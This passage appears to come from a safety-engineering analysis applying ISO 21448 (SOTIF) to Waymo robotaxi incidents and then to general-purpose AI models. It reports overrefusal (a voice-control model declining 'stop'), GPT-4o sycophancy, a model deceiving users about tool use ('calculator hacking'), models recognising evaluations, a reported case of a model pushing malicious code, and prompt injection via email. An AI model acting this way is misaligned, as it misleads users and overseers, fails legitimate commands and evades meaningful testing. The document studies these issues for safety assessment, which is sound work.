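
The incident of 12 January shows another cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, describes how the empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

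The car had detected that it needed help and sent the right query. Changing the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented what followed. A recall usually describes one defect, but several defects can produce the same hazardous behaviour, and any of them can endanger the children boarding the bus.

NHTSA has since stated that most of the incidents in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the fix. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and schools were closed for part of that period. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected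 its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### Waymo and the flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and kept going. The flood swept it away. Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* describes this as the second flood incident involving the company's cars in the city within a month.

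The sensors had detected the water, but on faster roads the software might slow the car for deep water without stopping it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so this weakness had probably been in the fleet for four years before a flood exposed it. The filing doesn't show whether Waymo's engineers had misjudged the scenario or never considered it.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction was quick to introduce, but it works only as well as the company can predict floods. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

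In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. In November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco during a storm after several cars were unable to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car that blocks traffic is less dangerous to its passengers than one that enters deep water, but the fleet still had no good way to handle a flood.

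### The fleet's overall record

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published a study of driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains the method. Human drivers are generally expected to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or substantial damage, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to NHTSA. The researchers therefore went through the federal reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, and kept the ones that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes with the automation engaged, 22% remained. Waymo's driverless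 cars accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles:

64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

The human rate was 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. With only 64 crashes, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, it had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

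Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgement, and a stricter or looser reading would change the rate. The researchers counted any crash with a deployed airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Streetsblog USA (2026) accepted the result but argued that human drivers are far too low a benchmark.

IIHS complained that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The reports also needed so much cleaning that the institute considers the reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. NHTSA built the federal crash database mainly to find defects and enforce recalls.

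The data also cover only crashes, a gap that matters for clause 13. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the mandatory crash report prompted a federal investigation within five days. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone triggers no such report.

This partly explains how a fleet can have a good average and keep surprising its developer. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect, so these incidents would not have changed the crash rate. The study also ended in 2024, before any of the Waymo incidents described above.

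Even surprises that cause crashes barely affect the average crash rate. Suppose a new kind of surprise causes one police-reportable crash every 10 million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 crashes per million miles, still 66% below the human rate. But a fleet that drives two million miles a week would have such a crash every five weeks, or about ten a year. If the fleet doubled in size, it would have about twenty a year at the same rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports this pattern in Los Angeles, where accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

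Average safety depends mostly on common situations, such as braking for the car ahead, where software has a large advantage because it never gets tired or drunk. Good performance in these situations is weak evidence that the software will handle the rare scenarios that produce surprises.

A long driving record also doesn't establish that a release is safe. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost the distance the zero-event rule requires for fatal crashes at 95% confidence. But the rule assumes that the software stays the same, and Waymo's miles come from many versions. The August 2025 release showed that an update can make a car worse in a situation it used to handle.

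### Who finds the unknown scenarios

Critics object that monitoring turns the public into test subjects. If the developer counts on finding dangerous scenarios after release, somebody on the road has to encounter them first, and that person may be a child getting off a school bus who, unlike a passenger, never chose to be involved. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes Dave Cortese, a California state senator, who accused Waymo of "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding as fast as it could. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the first school bus case an "edge case". She also said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety.

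Developers reply that they release in stages. Starting in August 2024, Waymo extended its service south from San Francisco in steps. When it began offering freeway rides in November 2025, only some riders could get them at first. FOX 11 reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* that its request for a freeway ride failed.

Suppose a dangerous scenario occurs once every million miles, and the developer needs eight weeks to fix it after the first event.

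| | Large fleet | Small fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per week | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Average time to the first event | Half a week | 5 weeks |
| Expected further events before the repair | 16 | 1.6 |

The small fleet has a tenth as many repeats, but the first event still happens, only later. Staging the release therefore works well for scenarios that usually end harmlessly, such as most unnecessary braking, but less well if the first event may kill someone.

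Companies have to stage software updates as well as expansion to new cities and roads. The August 2025 release was in most of Waymo's cars within about four weeks, and the first known school bus event followed within days. Waymo linked 12 citations to this defect. If it had kept the new version in a tenth of its fleet for two months, it might have received one or two citations.

A developer has to be willing to return to an earlier stage of release. Waymo did so within a day of the San Antonio flood. But it refused a request from Austin's school district to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

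Waymo pointed to its overall safety record, which is relevant. Over the 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the repair, average human drivers would have had about 65 police-reportable crashes, and Waymo's cars would have had about 20 at the rate in the IIHS study. Taking every car off the road might therefore have caused more harm than it prevented. But the district had asked Waymo to suspend service for only a few hours a day, which would have removed most of the risk to the children while cutting far fewer robotaxi miles than a full suspension.

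Waymo's freeway service shows what happens when a company resumes service too early. Waymo paused it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter a zone because they failed to recognise it or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the service resumed in July and expanded in August. In November, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

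California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, six months after the first pause. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice later that month, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Clause 12 leaves the release decision to the developer, but the state now makes that decision for California's freeways, and the DMV will lift the ban only after Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

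## Specifying a general-purpose AI model and searching for its unsafe scenarios

ISO wrote clauses 5 to 8 for road vehicles, but some AI safety researchers think the approach also suits general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls SOTIF "particularly relevant to general-purpose AI" because SOTIF considers cases where a system operates correctly but unforeseen circumstances still make it a risk.

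This claim has little support, as it appears in a single sentence with no citation. A table in the same chapter lists SOTIF among the ways to reduce risk and attributes it to many engineering fields, but the only example is road vehicles and the only source is ISO 21448 itself. The chapter on risk management practices in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) omits SOTIF, though it includes some related methods, such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), safety cases and written specifications of a model's behaviour. Its lists are only illustrative, so the omission doesn't imply a change of view.

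Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a better argument, which fits SOTIF closely. She objects that AI developers often treat a system as safe once it does what people want, which they call alignment. Safety engineering treats what people want as a requirement and defines safety as the absence of harm, including harm from a system that meets all its requirements. For example, a chatbot that writes a dangerous crash diet for a user who asked for one does what the user wanted but can still harm them.

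The best reason to doubt the claim comes from the 2025 report that made it, which describes open-ended domains where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. Car developers can at least start from a list of roads, although they can't anticipate everything either.

### Three deployments

How much of the procedure carries over depends on the job the model does. Three deployments cover most of the range.

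The first is a language model whose only task is to turn a driver's spoken requests into commands for a car. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source system of this kind, Talk2Drive, in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. Speech recognition software transcribes the driver's words, and a language model interprets them and produces a computer command that controls the vehicle.

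The second is a general chat assistant that anyone can use for anything. The third is an agent, a model that plans and carries out a task using software tools, with little supervision. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, files and payment system and tells it to settle last year's supplier accounts overnight.

| | Voice control in a car | Chat assistant | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
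| Specify the function | Yes, in detail | Only as general conduct | The goal and limits, but not every step |
| Bound the domain | Mostly, with checks outside the model | Hardly | By limiting its tools and accounts |
| List the hazards | Yes | Only by broad type | For each tool, unless a tool can run any code |
| Search for triggering conditions | Partly | Only by sampling | Partly, but the agent creates new conditions as it works |

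### Writing down the function

For voice control, a developer can write most of what clause 5 requires, including when the function is active and how much authority it has over the car. The developer might require the car to start braking within half a second of the word "stop". In Feakins and colleagues' tests, some models responded in under 0.1 seconds, while some of the more capable ones took many seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second and 100 metres in five seconds. A slow model is an ordinary performance insufficiency, which the developer can deal with under ISO 21448 in the same way as a slow camera.

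One model also refused an instruction to stop. The team links this to overrefusal, the tendency of models to decline harmless requests because they were trained to be cautious. If that explanation is right, caution that the developer built in for safety became hazardous once the model was in a car. The team used only 30 spoken commands and four models from 2025 or earlier. It presents the results as evidence that such failures exist and doesn't estimate how common they are.

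The office agent's goal is easier to specify than its steps. The instruction "Settle the accounts" doesn't specify whether the agent may offer a discount or threaten a lawsuit. The company can still specify the agent's authority, for example by requiring a manager's approval for any payment above $500.

A chat assistant has no single function to specify, so the nearest substitute is a behaviour specification, a document that defines how a model should behave in various situations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several AI companies use such documents and publish at least parts of them. OpenAI's Model Spec is one example.

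| Clause 5 requires | What the Model Spec provides |
|---|---|
| Goals | Broad aims, such as helping users without harming others |
| Authority | A ranking of whose instructions take priority: OpenAI's, then those of the company deploying the model, then the user's |
| Interaction with people | Detailed guidance with worked examples |
| Operating conditions | No list of conditions outside which the model should not work |
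| Fallback | Declining, asking a question or admitting uncertainty |

This is a useful description of conduct, but it differs from a functional specification. An engineer can test whether a car exceeds 45 mph, but testing whether an answer is helpful takes judgement, and two testers may disagree. The document also doesn't determine what the model does. Developers train a model towards it and then have to find out how closely the model follows it. By Khlaaf's argument, even a model that followed the document perfectly would have met a requirement but might still be unsafe.

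Researchers still regard defining a system's purpose as unfinished work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as a priority separate from checking that the system works as specified.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

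Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

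The case fits ISO's chain from insufficiency to harm:

| ISO's term | In the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The combined rewards favoured answers that please |
| Triggering condition | A user seeks approval for a bad idea |
| Hazardous behaviour | The model endorses the idea |
| Harm | The user acts on it and gets hurt |

This insufficiency is harder to classify. The published Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the gap was in the rewards and tests meant to implement it. ISO counts errors in such derived requirements as insufficiencies of specification, and on that reading the update had one, similar to the one in Uber's rules for jaywalkers.

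The user trial was also a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to seek. A more flattering model could therefore score better on both the reward and the trial. For example, a user who is told that quitting their job is a brilliant idea may well give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the decision a month later.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. In ISO's terms, the company moved a scenario into area 2 and gave its reviewers a reason to reject the next release.

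### Drawing a domain around language

Khlaaf proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain (ODD), as car developers do. She argues that without one, nobody can evaluate the risk of general models, because they have too many applications. Her taxonomy has five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance;
- the people involved, such as users and those whose data trained the model;
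- the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability;
- assets, such as data, money and equipment.

Assessors review the categories for hazards that could arise from their interaction. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer detection system has been trained on a dataset that underrepresents some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the potential harm is a missed cancer. This is close to an ISO 21448 analysis because it includes both an insufficiency and a triggering condition.

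The categories contain 17 applications, 8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 characteristics and 7 assets, counting only the main entries. Taking one from each gives 108,528 combinations. At 15 minutes per combination, one assessor working 40 hours a week would need 13 years. Choosing a single application leaves 6,384 combinations, or about 40 weeks of work. Confining a model to one application therefore makes a systematic search feasible at this level of detail.

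However, several categories in Khlaaf's taxonomy work better as a checklist for finding hazards than as limits on use like those in a car's ODD. A car's ODD can exclude snow, but a health service can't reasonably exclude users of a certain race or age group because the model works badly for them.

The boundary between applications is also hard to detect. A user who asks a chat assistant which running shoes to buy for a sore knee is both shopping and asking for medical advice. A car can compare its position with a map to detect when it is leaving its domain, but a chat assistant has to infer this from what the user writes, using the same kind of model whose limits are the reason for the boundary.

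A more basic objection is that a prompt can define a new function. A chat user can turn a writing aid into a debt adviser with one sentence, while a driver has no similar way to change what emergency braking does. By the logic of ISO 21448, the developer would have to return to clause 5 after each such change, which could happen millions of times a day.

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard procedure for approving generic vehicles. Assessing each use works well for a company that deploys a model for one purpose and blocks all others. A general chat assistant is a product because its developer leaves those other uses open. The developer can assess the most common uses but has to rely on general rules of conduct for the rest.

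Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest the opposite approach of using "micro-ODDs", or very small domains, as one way to reduce how much a system has to rely on AI-based perception. For example, the voice control system could treat parking as a separate domain and reject any command to drive faster than 5 mph there. The car would know from its map that it was in a car park, so the model would not determine which domain applied. Similarly, the office agent could have access to only one supplier's records at a time.

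### Which harms count

ISO's definition of harm covers only damage to people's health. That suits voice control in a car, but it would exclude most of what an office agent could do wrong, such as paying the wrong supplier. The sycophantic update might cause harm in this sense if it damaged someone's mental health, but not if it only led them to make a bad investment.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why this matters more for AI than for earlier machines. AI replaces people in activities that require language and judgement, so its failures can affect personal wellbeing, relationships and society. Khlaaf adapts a US military safety standard to cover such harms:

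| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, significant loss of systems or assets |
| Critical | Manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors affecting many people |
| Major | Injury, or consequential errors affecting a few people |
| Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

The narrow definition is easy to replace, but the wider one makes clause 6 harder to apply. An agent that wiped a company's records could fall into the same category as one that killed somebody. A developer could separate these harms, but would then have to set a limit for each and decide how to compare them.

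Each limit also needs a justification. Some AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. This resembles the GAMAB rationale for cars, which compares a new system with existing ones, but the baseline for AI models can rise with each release. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk and the company compares it only with the previous release, the total risk rises by 63%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established mechanism exists for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

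The mismatch is larger for deliberate misuse. ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse and cybersecurity threats, while most AI companies' safety frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. A developer who followed only the standard would therefore leave out much of what the industry considers most dangerous.

A defender of applying SOTIF to general-purpose AI can reply that car makers also use a separate standard for cybersecurity, and that this doesn't make SOTIF useless. Khlaaf adds that a safety assessment can treat a security threat as one type of hazard. ISO 21448 already covers foreseeable misuse, which for a chatbot would include relying on it instead of seeing a doctor.

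These replies justify using SOTIF for part of the problem, but its reasoning about rare conditions doesn't apply to the rest. A phrase that makes a model give dangerous instructions might come up by chance once in a billion conversations, but anyone who discovers it can use it as often as they like and share it. By contrast, ice falls from trucks at roughly the same rate whether or not anyone knows that a car handles it badly.

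A single insufficiency can also expose an agent to both attacks and accidents. An attacker can hijack an agent by placing instructions where it will read them, such as in an email. ISO would treat this as a cybersecurity problem. But suppose the agent finds an old email in which a manager told a colleague to delete the supplier folder, and it deletes the folder. The weakness is the same, but this case belongs in a SOTIF analysis because nobody attacked the agent. A developer should probably look for both kinds of scenario at once.

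### Searching for triggers

STPA carries over fairly well to systems with a defined task. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied it to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, they found previously unrecognised hazards in how the technology fitted into its social setting. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend developing new methods of hazard analysis for AI.

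An analyst can apply the method's guide words to each of the office agent's tools. The table shows this for the payment tool.

| Guide word | Unsafe action | Possible triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent doesn't pay a valid invoice | The invoice is a blurred photograph |
| Wrong | The agent pays the same bill twice | The supplier sent it again under a new number |
| Too early | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The delivery note belongs to another order |
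| Too long | The agent keeps paying for a cancelled service | The cancellation went to a colleague's mailbox |

Twenty tools and six guide words give the analyst a manageable 120 combinations to consider. An agent is easier to analyse than a chat assistant in one respect, because its list of tools limits what it can do. That advantage disappears if a tool can run any code the agent writes. Talk2Drive has a similar weakness, because the model's output becomes a computer command.

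The list of single actions also doesn't cover sequences. Twenty tools allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten steps, and an agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps. Suppose the agent misreads an email and notes that a supplier has gone out of business. Three hours later, it relies on that note and cancels its orders with the supplier. The cancellation is reasonable given the note, so an engineer who tested each step separately might find nothing wrong after the first mistake.

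Feakins and colleagues note that language models are not built to follow a continuous situation like driving, so it is unclear whether a model has a consistent picture of the world from one moment to the next. They ran their tests with the memory of earlier runs switched off, so the tests couldn't reveal errors that build up from one run to another.

For a chat assistant, the triggering condition may be a particular wording, a language or the mood of a conversation, and engineers cannot use sensor physics to decide where to start looking. Developers mostly rely on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Khlaaf thinks the name is misleading, because in cybersecurity a red team tests how well an organisation detects and responds to an attack. She considers AI developers' version closer to stress testing, a search for unusual inputs that lead to unknown failures.

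The method is useful for moving scenarios from area 3 to area 2, but much less useful for showing that few remain in area 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they get.

### Guards, prompts and retraining

When a search finds an unsafe scenario, clause 8 requires a repair. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet make a learned model reliable enough to perform a critical task on its own. They recommend surrounding it with guards, which are simpler systems that monitor its behaviour and can intervene. Ideally, at least the last guard is conventional software that engineers fully understand.

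In the car, a guard could compare each command with the speed limit and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and block dangerous commands. It would not help if the model refused to stop, because there would be no command to block. The car would then need another way to brake, such as software that recognises the word "stop" without relying on the model. But the word might also come up in ordinary conversation, so this fix could introduce a new cause of unnecessary braking.

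Guards depend on a clear definition of what counts as an error. For the office agent, the company can define some errors precisely, such as a payment to an account that isn't on its list of suppliers. A chat assistant's errors are rarely so easy to define. Whether it is dangerous to tell someone to stop taking a medicine depends on the person, the medicine and what their doctor has said. The guard therefore has to interpret language too, and may fail in the same cases as the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters of this kind as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them.

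The simplest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, suggests specifying values for an AI system. Feakins and colleagues note that for a company using somebody else's model, this means telling the model in plain text how to behave. They quote a comparison of this approach to "a fox guarding the henhouse", because the same model that might misbehave has to follow the instruction. Such prompts have shown some early success elsewhere but remain unproven in safety-critical systems.

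Retraining can have side effects far from the original problem. Feakins and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found in 2023 that further training a model on apparently harmless data could have unintended consequences. A car developer who retrains a pedestrian detector at least knows what it will be used for, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to recheck every use after retraining, including uses that only customers know about.

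Many companies also restrict use with a written acceptable use policy. This has the same weakness as the road restrictions in Tesla's manual, which the software didn't enforce.

### When the developer and the deployer are different companies

ISO expects a company that puts a model in a car to look for the model's limitations together with the supplier. This usually isn't possible with a general-purpose model, because its developer built it without that car in mind and discloses little about its training. Under ISO/PAS 8800, training data must also be traceable to requirements, but the deployer of a closed model can't trace it.

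Feakins and colleagues therefore divide the work into upstream assurance, which concerns the model in general, and downstream assurance, which concerns its use in a particular vehicle. Neither is enough alone, as overrefusal shows. The model's developer might see one unnecessary refusal among thousands of chat answers as a minor annoyance. The car maker would see a vehicle that doesn't stop, but would have no access to the training that caused the refusal.

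A safety case can connect the two by covering both. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) proposes a structure for this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs physical safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical evidence to them, and builds on established safety practice. It applies to both narrow systems and general-purpose models. Including the other ethical concerns helps with ISO's narrow definition of harm, but the structure can't supply missing evidence about a model's training.

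Feakins, Habli and their colleagues ran into this when they wrote a safety argument for voice-controlled steering. They considered two causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering: a slow model and a misaligned one. For misalignment, the argument required evidence from choosing the model, evaluating it and adding safeguards. In the evaluation, the models made consistent errors in the commands they wrote, so a deployer would first have to train a model further for the task. The argument also required a monitor to catch unsafe behaviour while the car was moving, but the team left that part incomplete because it was unclear how the monitor would work.

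## Estimating the remaining risk of a general-purpose AI model

Applying clauses 9 to 13, which run from testing to monitoring, to a general-purpose model can start with a simple calculation. If a developer runs the model 10,000 times without a bad outcome, they can use the zero-event rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, up to about 30,000 uses a day could still go wrong.

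The table applies the rule to the three deployments from the previous section, with invented numbers of uses.

| | Voice control in a car | Chat assistant | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | A spoken request | An answer | A whole night's work |
| Uses per day | 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Bad outcomes per day still possible after 10,000 clean runs | 300 | 30,000 | 0.3 |
| Clean runs needed to show less than one a day | 3 million | 300 million | 3,000 |

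Developers can run software much faster than they can drive cars. A chat assistant with 100 million uses a day produces 300 million answers in three days. The agent needs the fewest runs, but each takes longer. At eight hours per run, a hundred copies working in parallel would need ten days. Completing enough runs is therefore often practical, and it is harder to establish whether the results apply to real use.

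### Testing a known scenario more than once

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request safely one time and harmfully the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single test misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they recorded one answer with the model always choosing the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers.

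| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The developer therefore needs to measure how often the system fails in a known scenario, rather than just record that it passed a test. To show that the voice control system ignores the word "stop" less than once in 100,000 times, the developer needs about 300,000 runs of that command without a failure, spread over different voices, speeds and background noises.

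The rate may also apply only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading prejudice, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, even though an engineer would have treated both wordings as the same scenario.

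### Making the tests resemble use

Developers often test models on prompts chosen to be difficult. Like a test route with extra bridges, this finds problems sooner but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure that frequency directly.

The team takes real conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. AI graders then check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of answers that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same graders examine real conversations with it, and the results show how accurate the forecast was.

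Across three releases, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where the team could compare the method with tests on difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

But for GPT-5.4, the only release where the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, the method did no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change. Many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. At 100 million answers a day, the forecast amounts to 1,700 cases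 a day and the measured rate to 35,200.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering may therefore reduce the errors.

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files, websites and other people's systems. A developer can't run an unreleased agent on the real ones, since it might do the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own employees, giving the model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to the network. An AI judge then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and imitated sessions. It chose the imitation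 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the model had none of these aids. This is encouraging for coding, but a company testing an agent that settles accounts would also need to imitate suppliers who reply, complain and change their minds.

### What one clean run is worth

Even realistic runs support the bound only under certain assumptions, the first being about what counts as one exposure. Suppose the office agent takes 200 steps a night and the developer has recorded 10,000 clean steps. That is only 50 nights of work, so the bound is about 6% per night. Counting steps would give a bound of 3 in 10,000 per step, which looks far better but barely accounts for mistakes that build up over hours. Chat has a similar problem, because a user who dislikes an answer can ask again. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, someone who tries 100 times has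 about a 1% chance of getting one.

The mix of uses also has to stay the same for the estimate to hold. Suppose a chat assistant gives ruinous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations about tax, and tax makes up 0.5% of conversations in most months but 5% in April. The rate of ruinous tax advice across all conversations then rises from 5 to 50 per million in April, even though the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models at the time. Old conversations also can't represent tasks that people will try only once a more capable model is available.

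The assumption of independence fails more easily for a general-purpose AI model than for a car. A developer who runs 100 tasks 100 times each has 10,000 runs, but if failure depends mainly on the task, the evidence is closer to 100 runs and the bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Deployed copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. If a company adds a sentence that the model misreads to the standard instructions of its customer service assistant, all of its customers may meet the same failure on the same day. A hundred human employees given that sentence would probably not all misread it.

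A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones. Evidence that a model recognises tests doesn't prove that it acts differently in them, and experts disagree about how much recognition matters. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the developer Anthropic could not agree on whether newer models had behaved better in one evaluation because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

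### Forecasting answers too rare to observe

Safety training makes the remaining risk harder to measure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a freshly trained model often gives undesirable answers frequently, and that later training only makes them improbable. They become too rare to show up in tests, but they can still occur when the model is in service.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such answers from small samples. Their method gives every query a probability *p* of producing the behaviour, even if no test has yet produced it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful sentence is without waiting for it to appear.

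The team then turns each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that the score of the most dangerous query in a sample should rise linearly with the logarithm of the sample size. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger samples.

Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds again.

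| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

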